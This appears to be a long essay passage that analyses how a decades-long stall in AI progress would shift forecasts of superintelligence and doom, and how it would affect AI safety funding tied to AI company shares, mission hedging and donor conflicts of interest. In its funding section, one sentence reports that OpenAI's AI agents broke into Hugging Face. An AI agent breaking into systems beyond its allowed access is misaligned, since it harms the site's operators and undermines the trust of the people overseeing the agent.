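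Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also highlights METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If much of the recent progress comes from better research, a shortage of electricity may matter less than it seemed to in 2024. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

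By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Yet according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI's help made up for research getting harder. But a safety report and an interview about a company's successes have different purposes, and I would rely more on the report's measurements.

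Recent evidence doesn't show a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The newsletter Understanding AI reports METR's estimates of the longest programming task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. These rose from 40 minutes for the best model of December 2024 to 12 hours for one released in February 2026. Progress may well slow around 2030 if spending can no longer keep up. A stall starting in the next year or two looks unlikely, and one lasting thirty years looks even less likely.

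### How a fruitless search lowers a probability

If a stall came anyway, how much should it change a forecast? *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works through a simpler version of this problem. You are looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in your desk. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is there, it is equally likely to be in any of them. You search four drawers and don't find it.

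If the letter is in the desk, you had a 50% chance of missing it so far. If it is somewhere else, you were certain to miss it. The chance that it is in the desk is now

(0.80 × 0.50) / (0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 1) ≈ 0.67,

or 67%. The chance that it is in the next drawer, however, has gone up, because there are only four left.

| Drawers searched | Chance that it is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
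|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The three psychologists call these the long-term and short-term hope functions. A geneticist told them he had once waited for a dean to telephone between ten and eleven in the morning. As the hour went by, he rightly became both less confident that the dean would call and more nervous about starting another bottle of flies in case the call interrupted him.

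The desk analogy fits AI research only for someone who knows roughly how many drawers there are. Suppose a researcher is fairly sure that superintelligence needs at most a thousand times the computing power of today's largest systems. A thousand is about ten doublings, so she has ten drawers. If nine doublings fail, she should doubt her theory more, but she should also think the tenth is more likely to succeed than she did at the start. Most people have no such limit in mind, so a long failure should lower both their estimate that the next doubling will succeed and their estimate that any will.

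It's a mistake to start out 100% certain that today's methods lead to superintelligence, because no stall could correct that belief. In an example from Falk and colleagues, Sherlock Holmes is sure that a pearl is inside one of six plaster busts, so each empty bust he smashes makes him more confident that the next one holds it. Someone equally sure about today's methods could stay confident through any number of years without progress.

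In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson applied the same sort of reasoning to AGI. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort went into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI. To work out what that person should expect, he treated each year without AGI as a failed trial.

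The oldest rule for such cases comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* failures in a row, it gives the next trial a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). Sixty-four empty years would give a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high, because the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. He prefers to start at about 1 in 300, which gives

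chance in the next year = 1 / (300 + failed years)

and about 4% by 2036.

In this version, thirty more years without AGI barely change the estimate. After seventy years without AGI, as of 2026, the formula gives a chance of about 7.5% over the next thirty years. If AGI doesn't arrive in that time, the chance for the following thirty years is 7%. Someone who always thought AGI might take centuries has little reason to be surprised by another three decades without it. Davidson similarly argues that the failure to develop AGI before 2021 was not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036.

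He also counted trials by the work of researchers, which raised his central estimate for 2036 to 8%, and by increases in computing power, which raised it to 15%, because he expected both to grow quickly. His overall figure was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out everything that people had learned from looking at AI systems themselves, so the figures are a starting point and a poor forecast for anyone who knows what AI could do by 2026.

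Counting effort helps show why the cause of a stall matters. If researchers keep working and computing power keeps doubling throughout a technical stall, every doubling is another failed trial. There are no trials to learn from during a halt, and there might be a few after a crash.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a shorter explanation of Davidson's method, thinks the whole approach is useless. The commenter argues that there was no clear first trial, and that it makes no sense to give one a probability that is relevant to later ones. Research does build on itself in a way that opening drawers doesn't. But the trials don't have to be real events for Davidson's method to work. He only has to spread belief reasonably over how much effort AGI will take, then remove the part that failure has ruled out. How to spread that belief is still largely a matter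 of judgement, as he admits.

### Thirty empty years, worked through

People who fear AI doom usually expect superintelligence much sooner than Davidson's formula implies, so a stall should change their estimates more. Ravi, another invented forecaster, is unsure which of two theories is right. The "near" theory is that today's methods are almost good enough, and superintelligence has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year. The "far" theory is that today's methods lack something important, and the yearly chance is 0.5%. Ravi gives the near theory a 70% chance of being right and the far theory 30%.

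If near is true, the chance of thirty empty years is 0.93 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 0.113. If far is true, it is about 0.860. Ravi's chance of superintelligence within thirty years is therefore

0.70 × (1 − 0.113) + 0.30 × (1 − 0.860) ≈ 0.66,

or 66%. Now suppose the thirty years go by, with researchers trying throughout, and superintelligence does not arrive. That would have been surprising on the near theory and unsurprising on the far one, so his belief in near falls to

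(0.70 × 0.113) / (0.70 × 0.113 + 0.30 × 0.860) ≈ 0.235.

For the following thirty years he gets

0.235 × 0.887 + 0.765 × 0.140 ≈ 0.32,

or 32%. His view changes gradually along the way.

| Empty years so far | Belief in "near" | Chance of arrival in the next thirty years | Years until the chance of arrival reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 66% | 16 |
| 10 | 54% | 55% | 24 |
| 20 | 38% | 42% | 48 |
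| 30 | 24% | 32% | 85 |

If Ravi agrees with Maria that there is a 20% chance of doom once somebody builds superintelligence, and that doom would follow quickly, his estimate of doom over the next thirty years is about 6%. He had estimated about 13% for the previous thirty.

A more confident forecaster would change their estimate less. Someone who began with 95% on near would lower their chance of arrival from 85% to 67%, which was Ravi's figure before the stall. If the thirty years had been a halt, both forecasters should return to their original figures on the day it ended.

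### Why no progress is worse than no arrival

So far Ravi has used only the fact that superintelligence did not arrive. That could be true even if AI had improved every year and was close to superintelligence by 2056. In a stall, AI would not have improved at all, and he should take that into account too.

Suppose that thirty years pass without superintelligence, and AI does not improve in that time. Ravi puts the chance of such a stall at 1% if the near theory is true and 10% if the far theory is true. (I chose these numbers, and nobody has good ones.) The stall is then ten times as likely under the far theory, so it divides the odds of the near theory by ten. His belief in the near theory falls from 24% to 3%, and his estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives in the next thirty years falls from 32% to 16%.

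The figure can't go much lower while Ravi has only these two theories, because the far theory alone gives 14% over thirty years. By 2056 he would surely want a third theory, in which superintelligence takes centuries or never comes. Giving that theory any serious weight would lower the figure further.

He should not change his estimate too much, because a single missing idea can hold up a whole field, and progress might restart quickly if that idea turned up in 2057. From outside, a field stuck on its last problem can look the same as one stuck on its first. Carlsmith's separate probabilities would not help him tell the two apart, because they leave the reason for a delay open.

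### The conditional estimate can move too

The sums for Ravi kept the conditional estimate fixed at 20%. Thirty years is long enough to change it.

The estimate could fall if people used the time well. Researchers would have decades to study existing AI systems, learn how training shapes their goals and test ways of controlling them. Governments could set up inspections and agree on what to do in an emergency. But a stall doesn't in itself give people a reason to do any of this. The work also needs funding, and a crash could ruin some of the donors who provide it.

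It could also rise if companies kept making better chips for other purposes while AI stood still, because whoever found the missing idea could immediately run it on an enormous amount of computing power. Epoch AI found that the chips used for AI training became about 28% more energy-efficient each year between 2010 and 2024. Thirty more years at that rate would multiply the work a data centre gets from the same electricity by about 1,600. The trend may well end sooner, but even a small part of that gain would make the first new system far more powerful than it would have been in 2026.

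The number of copies of a model matters as well as the quality of each one. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on a Google DeepMind paper called *From AGI to ASI*, describes how more computing power might produce superintelligence even if no single model ever got beyond human level. A thousand copies of a human-level model, growing tenfold each year, would become 100 million in five years, and together they could amount to a superintelligence. That would give people five years to notice problems. If enough hardware already existed when someone built the first human-level model, 100 million copies could be running within weeks.

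That would make the change from Yudkowsky and Soares's "before" to their "after" more sudden, and it would weaken the reply that AI will pass through a middle range first. The danger would be smaller after a crash, because companies would buy fewer chips, or after a halt that covered hardware as well as research. It would be greatest after a halt that banned large training runs but let chip production continue.

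After thirty years without superintelligence, Ravi thinks it has a 32% chance of arriving in the next thirty. If safety research has halved his conditional estimate to 10%, his estimate of doom in that period is about 3%. If unused hardware has instead doubled his conditional estimate to 40%, his estimate of doom is 13%, almost the same as before the stall. Someone could therefore properly account for thirty years without superintelligence and still report the same P(doom) as in 2026. But they would need to explain why they now thought superintelligence more dangerous, using evidence that other people could check, such as the amount of unused hardware.

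### Forecasts that keep moving

An outsider would find it hard to tell such a person from someone making excuses. This worried Bouchard, who feared that when the AI bubble burst, believers in imminent AGI would react in one of two ways.

They might reinterpret events to claim that they had been right. She compares this to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who in her view often looks for a way to declare his failed predictions essentially correct. Believers could say, for example, that AI would have advanced as they expected if safety campaigners had not persuaded companies to hold it back. They would then be calling a technical stall a deliberate halt, and would learn nothing from it. People could check this excuse, because a real halt leaves behind laws, inspectors and abandoned projects. If there were none of these in 2056, few people should believe that a halt had taken place.

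Or forecasters might postpone their predicted dates. Bouchard gives the example of Elon Musk, who since about 2018 has kept predicting that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year. She thought AI forecasters had begun to do the same. By her account, the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped to write, had become AI 2029, and the typical forecast for AGI on the website Metaculus had moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. She notes in a footnote that if the forecast kept slipping by three years per year, it would reach 2057 by 2033, though she agrees that this extrapolation is ridiculous.

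She also accepts that postponement is not wrong in itself. Ravi's figures suggest how to tell good postponement from bad. At the start, he gives superintelligence an even chance of arriving within 16 years, by 2042. After a ten-year stall, he gives it an even chance of arriving within another 24 years, by 2060. His date has moved 18 years in ten because he now takes the far theory more seriously. A person who is always one year away from success, like Musk in Bouchard's account, moves the date by one year each year and learns nothing from the failures. So a forecast that slips by several years at once may be a sign of honesty. Metaculus forecasts also moved to much earlier dates between 2021 and 2023, so the community does not seem to have been protecting a date.

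Several people replied that Bouchard had missed the point of the work. She had cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that current approaches would lead to AGI. One said that experts who tick "unlikely" may still mean a chance above 10%, and that a 10% chance this decade was more than enough to justify a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year. Another warned against reading precise percentages into such words, but agreed that a fairly low probability was still worth worrying about.

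Others in the thread doubted that a 10% chance of disaster was enough to decide the question, since money for AI safety could have gone to nuclear disarmament and some safety efforts might do harm. One commenter noted that supporters of AI safety had funded both an organisation that went on to speed AI up and campaigns to stop AI altogether, and thought it implausible that both were good causes. A 10% chance of disaster is a reason to look for something useful to do about it, but it does not show that any particular project is useful.

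The 10% argument also works only if the chance of superintelligence within ten years is still at least 10% after a stall. Ravi puts that chance at 38% before the stall. It falls to 16% after thirty years without superintelligence, which is still enough for the argument, but to 6% after thirty years with no progress of any kind. In that case, anyone who had justified their work by a 10% chance within the decade would need a new argument. They could lower the threshold, but they should then explain why they had not used the lower one in 2026.

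### What 2026 did to Bouchard's case

Bouchard wrote about a crash she expected within a few years. Her warning about how people might react to it still holds, but some of her reasons for thinking AI was near its limits look weaker now.

She said generative AI had little practical use for businesses. A year later METR thought AI caused most of the speed-up in Anthropic's research, which is a practical use. She mocked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, for predicting in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by that September, and then claiming that this had come true on many teams. He missed his deadline. But by October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, so he seems to have predicted a real change too early.

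She also took it as a warning sign that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had declared the age of scaling over. If the warning was that progress would soon slow, events in 2026 have contradicted it. A narrower warning, about scaling up reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), might still be right. Bouchard quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that another improvement as large as a new GPT generation, from reinforcement learning alone, would take a million times the total training compute of xAI's Grok 4. METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so that acceleration doesn't contradict Ord's calculation.

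Her complaint that people judge AI by artificial tests has held up better. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, and Lorica says it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. Bouchard's main claim, that AGI is not close, is still unresolved. The last year has been evidence against it, but a stall would be evidence for it.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

Bouchard asked how often people who expected the end of the world had been right, and suggested 0.00%. She also feared that believers would not learn from a failed forecast, and a famous case in psychology seemed to show this happening. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers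 would rescue her followers first. No saucers came. According to the book, the believers decided that their goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and began eagerly seeking converts. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which deals with how people cope when their beliefs clash with the facts.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been looking for converts well before December 1954. Afterwards Martin took back her prophecy, and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered with the group by inventing psychic messages. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

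Kelly also reviews research on other groups. Researchers who studied a Pentecostal group soon after the book came out did not find the burst of recruiting that the book would have predicted. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm when its predicted apocalypse did not happen, and two studies found that failed predictions made Jehovah's Witnesses less successful at winning converts or less active in seeking them. Two influential reviews had concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly thinks the reviews suffered from survivorship bias, because surviving groups are easier to study than vanished ones.

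*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a passage from The Debrief saying that not everyone accepts that this completely overturns the original study. Even so, nobody should now cite Martin's followers as proof that people believe more strongly when the evidence contradicts them. Many people seem to give up the belief, which is the sensible response.

The comparison with AI was always loose. Martin named a day, and by the next morning everyone could see that she was wrong, whereas a stall would become clear only over many years and would not refute the conditional claim. Survivorship bias could still mislead people in 2056, but in the opposite direction from the one Bouchard feared. Most of those who had changed their minds about AI doom would have left the field, so a journalist who called the remaining experts might find them as worried as ever and wrongly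 conclude that nobody in the field had learned anything in thirty years.

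## What a stall would do to the funding

Some people would lose their funding during a stall and leave the field without changing their minds about AI risk. Much of the field's private money comes from a few donors who own shares in AI companies. A stall would make those donors poorer and give them less reason to spend what they had left on AI risk.

### Who pays for the work

Dustin Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to the nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI brought in Redwood as an outside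 investigator after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The other private donors are smaller. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn partly finances, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. About half of Tallinn's giving goes elsewhere. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered around $10 million through Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million.

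In March, Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where this money goes. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion soon.

That estimate covers only grants. AI companies also pay their own safety researchers, and some companies support outside research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. Governments use taxes to fund bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, could give away a great deal, but its wealth depends on OpenAI's value.

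Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field who studies technology and culture, has spent years mapping the groups that warn of AI doom. By November 2025 she had counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, according to Fortune (2025), with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. In October 2026 she put the total at nearly $3 billion. This figure combines past grants, transfers and projections, so it is several times larger than what the field spends in a year. Such a total can also count a dollar twice, once when a donor puts it into a fund and again when the fund grants it. A stall could not affect the past grants, which recipients have mostly spent, but it could wipe out the projected funding.

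### Gifts that depend on a share price

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, said he expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Stan reports that Berger put this at four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a similar estimate of at least $37 billion a year from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe.

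Both estimates cover giving to all causes, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. But AI risk is a small field, so even 2% of Berger's $40 billion, or $800 million a year, might double its budget.

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private sale. That money went to the company. Its valuation of about $1.5 trillion matters more to charities, because it determines how much the donors' own shares are worth.

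Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. The value of that promise has already changed a lot.

| When | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Last private price | $79 billion |
| Offering, 19 November | $83 | $112 billion |
| End of first day | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| End of second day | About $84.50 | $114 billion |
| After an 80% fall from the offer price | $16.60 | $22 billion |

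The October value comes from Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The later values are calculated from the $112 billion that Pollard reports, the first-day price in Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) and a 13% fall the next day. In two days of trading, the pledge's value rose by $19 billion and then fell by $17 billion, although the pledged shares stayed the same. The founders could also withdraw the pledge, which Anthropic describes in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

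Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund and will match employees' gifts by up to three to one. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, reports a TechCrunch estimate of $80 billion in the fund, $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matches, not counting the founders' pledge. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of all these promises depends on the share price.

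Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If a stall began before then and investors noticed, those employees would be unable to sell or donate the shares as their value fell. If it began in 2032, many might already have sold their shares years earlier and put the money into something safer or given it away.

A stall could sharply reduce Anthropic's valuation without ruining the company. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about $44 billion a year, and was valued at about 34 times that annual rate. Investors pay that much because revenue is growing so fast, with a rise of about 1,200% in a year by Xinhua's figures. If the valuation fell by 80%, the company would still be worth $300 billion, or seven times its annual revenue, which would be respectable for a business that had stopped growing. During a stall, customers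 would go on paying for existing models, but rivals would have years to build equally good ones and sell them for less. Giving up on ever larger training runs could save companies money and help profits, but it probably wouldn't justify a valuation that assumed years of rapid growth.

Donors who own no Anthropic shares would also be at risk. Kelvin Wong, an analyst quoted by Xinhua, thinks a sustained fall in Anthropic's share price could make investors reconsider AI shares in general.

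### An invented foundation

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60% of it in AI shares. It gives away 7% of its money each year, half of it to work on AI risk. Then AI progress stalls, AI shares fall by 80%, and the foundation's other assets fall by 30%. Its trustees decide that AI risk now deserves only a quarter of their giving.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $6.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
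| Other investments | $4.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Total | $10.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Yearly giving | $700 million | $280 million |
| Yearly giving to work on AI risk | $350 million | $70 million |

Funding for AI risk work falls by 80%, while funding for the foundation's other causes falls by only 40%, from $350 million to $210 million. The trustees' change of priorities reduces AI risk funding almost as much as the market losses do. The market losses alone would reduce it to $140 million, and the change of priorities alone would reduce it to $175 million.

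Selling the AI shares beforehand would therefore not prevent most of the drop in AI risk funding. If the foundation had owned none, and its whole $10 billion had fallen by 30%, it would have $7 billion left and give $490 million a year. If a quarter of that went to AI risk, the field would get about $120 million, a third of what it had before.

A foundation that gives away 7% a year and earns 4% above inflation shrinks by about 3% a year. By the end of a thirty-year stall, the $4 billion would be down to about $1.6 billion in today's money, and work on AI risk would receive $28 million a year.

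Funders often ask for money, or offer it, on the grounds that AI is moving quickly. That argument would make little sense twenty years into a stall, so the trustees would have some reason to change their priorities. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research opened by predicting that 2025 would bring the most capable AI system in history, as 2024 had. It said this would require no breakthroughs, "just the same steady progress", and noted that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. One section of the Astralis Foundation's call is headed "The window is closing".

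Ravi, the invented forecaster, would also expect less danger. After thirty years without any progress, his estimate of doom over the next thirty would be about 3%, down from 13%, if his conditional estimate had not changed. Trustees who shared his view and gave in proportion to the risk would cut AI's share by more than half. They would have much less reason to cut it after a crash if researchers were still making progress, or after a halt, because someone would have to pay to check compliance.

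Donors might react before they knew which kind of slowdown they were in. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*, wrote that a 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his forecast for transformative AI, but would barely change his view of how much money the field should get. He expected many other people to react more strongly, and thought it would become harder to pass laws on AI for some years. Cancelled projects would hurt morale, leading to quarrels and bad press that would hurt it further. For a while, the field could lose much more money than the evidence justified.

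### How likely a crash is

The figure of 80% comes from *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions that Austin Chen wrote for a meeting on AI safety strategy in October 2026 and published the next month. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five commenters, who is usually optimistic about these companies, thought the chance was "not that low". The commenter had got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher.

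Option prices offer a rough check. Options are contracts that pay out if a share price moves far enough, so their prices show how big a move traders expect. In 2024 Todd used the prices of options on Nvidia, which makes AI chips, to estimate that its shares had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year. The same kind of calculation puts the chance of an 80% fall within two years at roughly 6%. Anthropic is younger than Nvidia and has a much shorter sales record, so 10% for the AI companies doesn't seem too high. On these numbers, a crash within two years is unlikely but much more likely than a stall that lasts for decades.

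Chen also asked how exposed the field's funding is. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the staff of AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation, had much of their wealth invested in AI, and added that the same might be true of much of the economy. Anthropic employees had told one commenter that if AI slowed down, the whole economy would too, though the commenter wasn't sure they were right. If they are, few investments would be safe, and the 30% fall assumed for the invented foundation's other assets could be too small.

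The field has lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the four Weiss-Blatt names, made his money in cryptocurrency, and his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. Todd modeled his forecast on that year's crypto crash, but predicted that an AI crash would cause a milder funding squeeze than the one that followed in 2023. His prediction was reasonable in May 2024, but it looks optimistic now that charities are making plans around Anthropic's shares.

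One of Chen's commenters wondered whether any of this mattered: "But maybe it's fine, because funding is worth much less in that world?" The reasoning is that the field needs less money if AI has stopped improving, and some donors invest on this theory.

### Mission hedging

Mission hedging means investing so that you have more money if the problem you care about turns out worse. A donor who worries about AI buys AI shares, so that if AI advances quickly and the danger grows, there is more money to deal with it. If AI stalls, the donor loses money but has less need of it. Tallinn has defended his investments this way, saying that his giving rises with his wealth and that the world needs it more if AI progresses faster.

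This could work even if AI shares are no better than other investments on average. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or to stall, and a dollar spent on safety does three units of good if AI advances quickly and one if it stalls.

| | AI advances | AI stalls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from a mixed portfolio | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Money from AI shares | $180 million | $20 million | $100 million |
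| Good done with the mixed portfolio | 300 million | 100 million | 200 million |
| Good done with AI shares | 540 million | 20 million | 280 million |

The AI shares do 40% more good with the same average amount of money, because they pay out when a dollar is most useful.

Todd thinks AI shares may also earn far more than the market. He imagines that AI transforms the economy and AI companies grow from 5% of the stock market to 50%. An investor who had bought only AI companies would then have ten times as much money as one who had bought the whole market, and about twenty times as much as one who had avoided AI companies altogether. Avoiding AI shares would therefore cost a donor far more than avoiding oil companies.

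The case depends on when a dollar is most useful. Ebenezer Dukakis, a commenter under Todd's post, suggested that people who are pessimistic enough about controlling AI should instead own investments that rise when AI shares fall. If doom is nearly certain once AI advances quickly, money does little good in that world, and a donor should prepare for the world in which a crash allows more time. If we reverse the two values in the example, so that a dollar does three units of good in a stall and one if AI advances, the AI shares do 120 million units of good on average, and the mixed portfolio still does 200 million.

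Donors would also struggle to spend a large sum well if it arrived suddenly. The example assumes that $180 million does 1.8 times as much good as $100 million, but with only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world, the last few million might go to weak projects. Hiring more grantmakers takes time, and there would be little time if AI advanced quickly.

Another weakness of the hedge is that share prices follow profits, and AI can become more dangerous without becoming more profitable. Nvidia's shares fell by 60% in 2022, according to Todd, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's shares could also fall while AI kept improving if cheap Chinese models took its customers or, as Chen's notes mention, if the government shut it down in favour of a rival. In either case the danger would remain, and a donor who had hedged with those shares would run out of money just when the field needed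 it. Owning shares in many AI companies would reduce this problem, but a general crash would still leave the donor poor, even if research soon recovered.

Mission hedging suits a long technical stall best, because the donor's wealth and the danger would fall together. Even then, $20 million might be too little. Research groups take years to build, and if progress restarted suddenly, there would be no time to rebuild those that had closed.

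### Colbourn's objection

Greg Colbourn, replying under Todd's post, told donors to sell their shares in AI companies. He compared an AI safety donor who invests in those companies to a climate donor who invests in oil or an animal welfare donor who invests in factory farms. His main worry was the conflict of interest. He imagined, for example, a donor who says he would support a pause if he thought it was possible, but privately wants his Anthropic shares to go up another tenfold first.

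As a partial solution, another commenter, Michael St. Jules, proposed that donors hold the shares in a foundation or a similar charitable account, so that they could not spend the gains on themselves. Colbourn answered that people who give to charity also enjoy having more to give, and asked who wouldn't want to be able to give away a billion dollars. This is a good point, because someone whose life's work is philanthropy may care more about the size of their foundation than about their personal wealth.

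St. Jules then asked whether donors should avoid index funds as well, since a few large technology companies made up about 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Colbourn thought not, because index funds are roughly neutral on AI and nobody can separate themselves from the economy completely. St. Jules disagreed that they were neutral and listed several funds that would be closer to it. A donor could follow Colbourn's advice, but it would be expensive if Todd's forecast came true.

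Their deepest disagreement was about whether anyone would have time to spend the gains. St. Jules expected AI to make a lot of money by automating ordinary work well before it became very dangerous. Colbourn agreed that AI shares would probably do well, but thought there might be only months between those gains and doom, which would make billions of dollars in the bank useless. Share gains can pay for a lot of research if they come over ten years, but mostly not if they come over six months. The case for mission hedging is therefore weakest for people who expect the fastest progress, unless they sell early.

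Todd admitted he was worried about bias and the field's credibility. He doubted that selling AI shares would solve the funding problem, because other investments, especially crypto, would probably fall in the same crash. On balance, he did not think the drawbacks of owning AI shares could cancel out a tenfold gain, but he felt "uneasy about it".

His comparison works for the influence donors get from money, but it is less convincing for what they say and whom they support in public. If a few rich donors could help bring about a halt but their investments made them hesitate, the lost opportunity could be much bigger than any gain on their shares. Nobody knows how likely that is, so the dispute between Todd and Colbourn remains open.

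### What donors gain from progress

If the hypothetical foundation's trustees campaigned for a halt and succeeded, and AI shares fell by 80%, the foundation would lose $4.8 billion. The trustees might think the halt was worth the loss, but it would be odd to accuse them of making up the danger to enrich themselves.

David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, made a related accusation in November 2025. Fortune reports that he called public distrust of AI manufactured and cited Weiss-Blatt's research on the donors. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complained that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. Some of the donors Sacks accused of paying for alarm also have the industry ties that Williams criticized.

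Donors who own AI shares gain if investors believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, and warnings about its dangers can encourage that belief. They lose if the warnings lead to a halt or strict limits on what companies may sell. The most profitable position for them would be that AI is powerful and risky, and that responsible companies, preferably the ones they own shares in, should keep building it. That is close to what Anthropic says about itself. A low estimate of the risk would often suit these donors just as well, because it would make strict laws less likely.

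Moskovitz, by contrast, has said that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. In the same statement to the New York Times, which Jacobine reproduces, he said that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing". Early in 2025 the couple had moved their stake, now worth billions, to a nonprofit that their spokesman would not name, so they will not profit personally when it sells the shares. Colbourn's point about generous people still applies, since a higher share price might give the couple more influence over good causes. But the stake would probably lose value if Anthropic slowed down, so his statement is hard to explain as a way of making money.

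Grant recipients usually have a simpler interest. They gain if donors keep believing the risk is high, and few would lose much directly if AI shares fell. But they depend on donors who would lose money. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations" (a derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else). This is not yet true of the whole field, since Redwood's $36 million came from a foundation whose wealth began with Facebook. It will be true of more of the field if Anthropic's staff and founders provide most of the new money. A halt in AI development could then bankrupt the donors of any grantee who asked for one.

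### Which money would last

Government funding would probably survive a stall best. Tax revenue falls in a recession, but by far less than 80%, and governments would still have reason to test existing systems. They would be less likely to keep paying for research on superintelligence. If a treaty halted AI progress, they might spend far more than before, because the treaty would need inspectors.

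| Source of money | How much a fall in AI shares would hurt it | What would probably continue in a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | A little, through lower taxes | Tests of existing systems, and inspections after a halt |
| AI companies' own budgets | A lot | Work that keeps products reliable and customers safe |
| Foundations with mixed investments | Moderately | Whatever the trustees still consider important |
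| Moskovitz and Tallinn | A lot, if Chen is right | Some research, since both cared about AI risk before the boom |
| Anthropic's staff, founders and fund, and the OpenAI Foundation | Most of all | Gifts from shares that they sold in time |

The companies' budgets are harder to predict than the table suggests. Research on controlling superintelligence would probably lose its funding, but the companies could use revenue to pay for the safety work that customers want, whatever happened to their share price.

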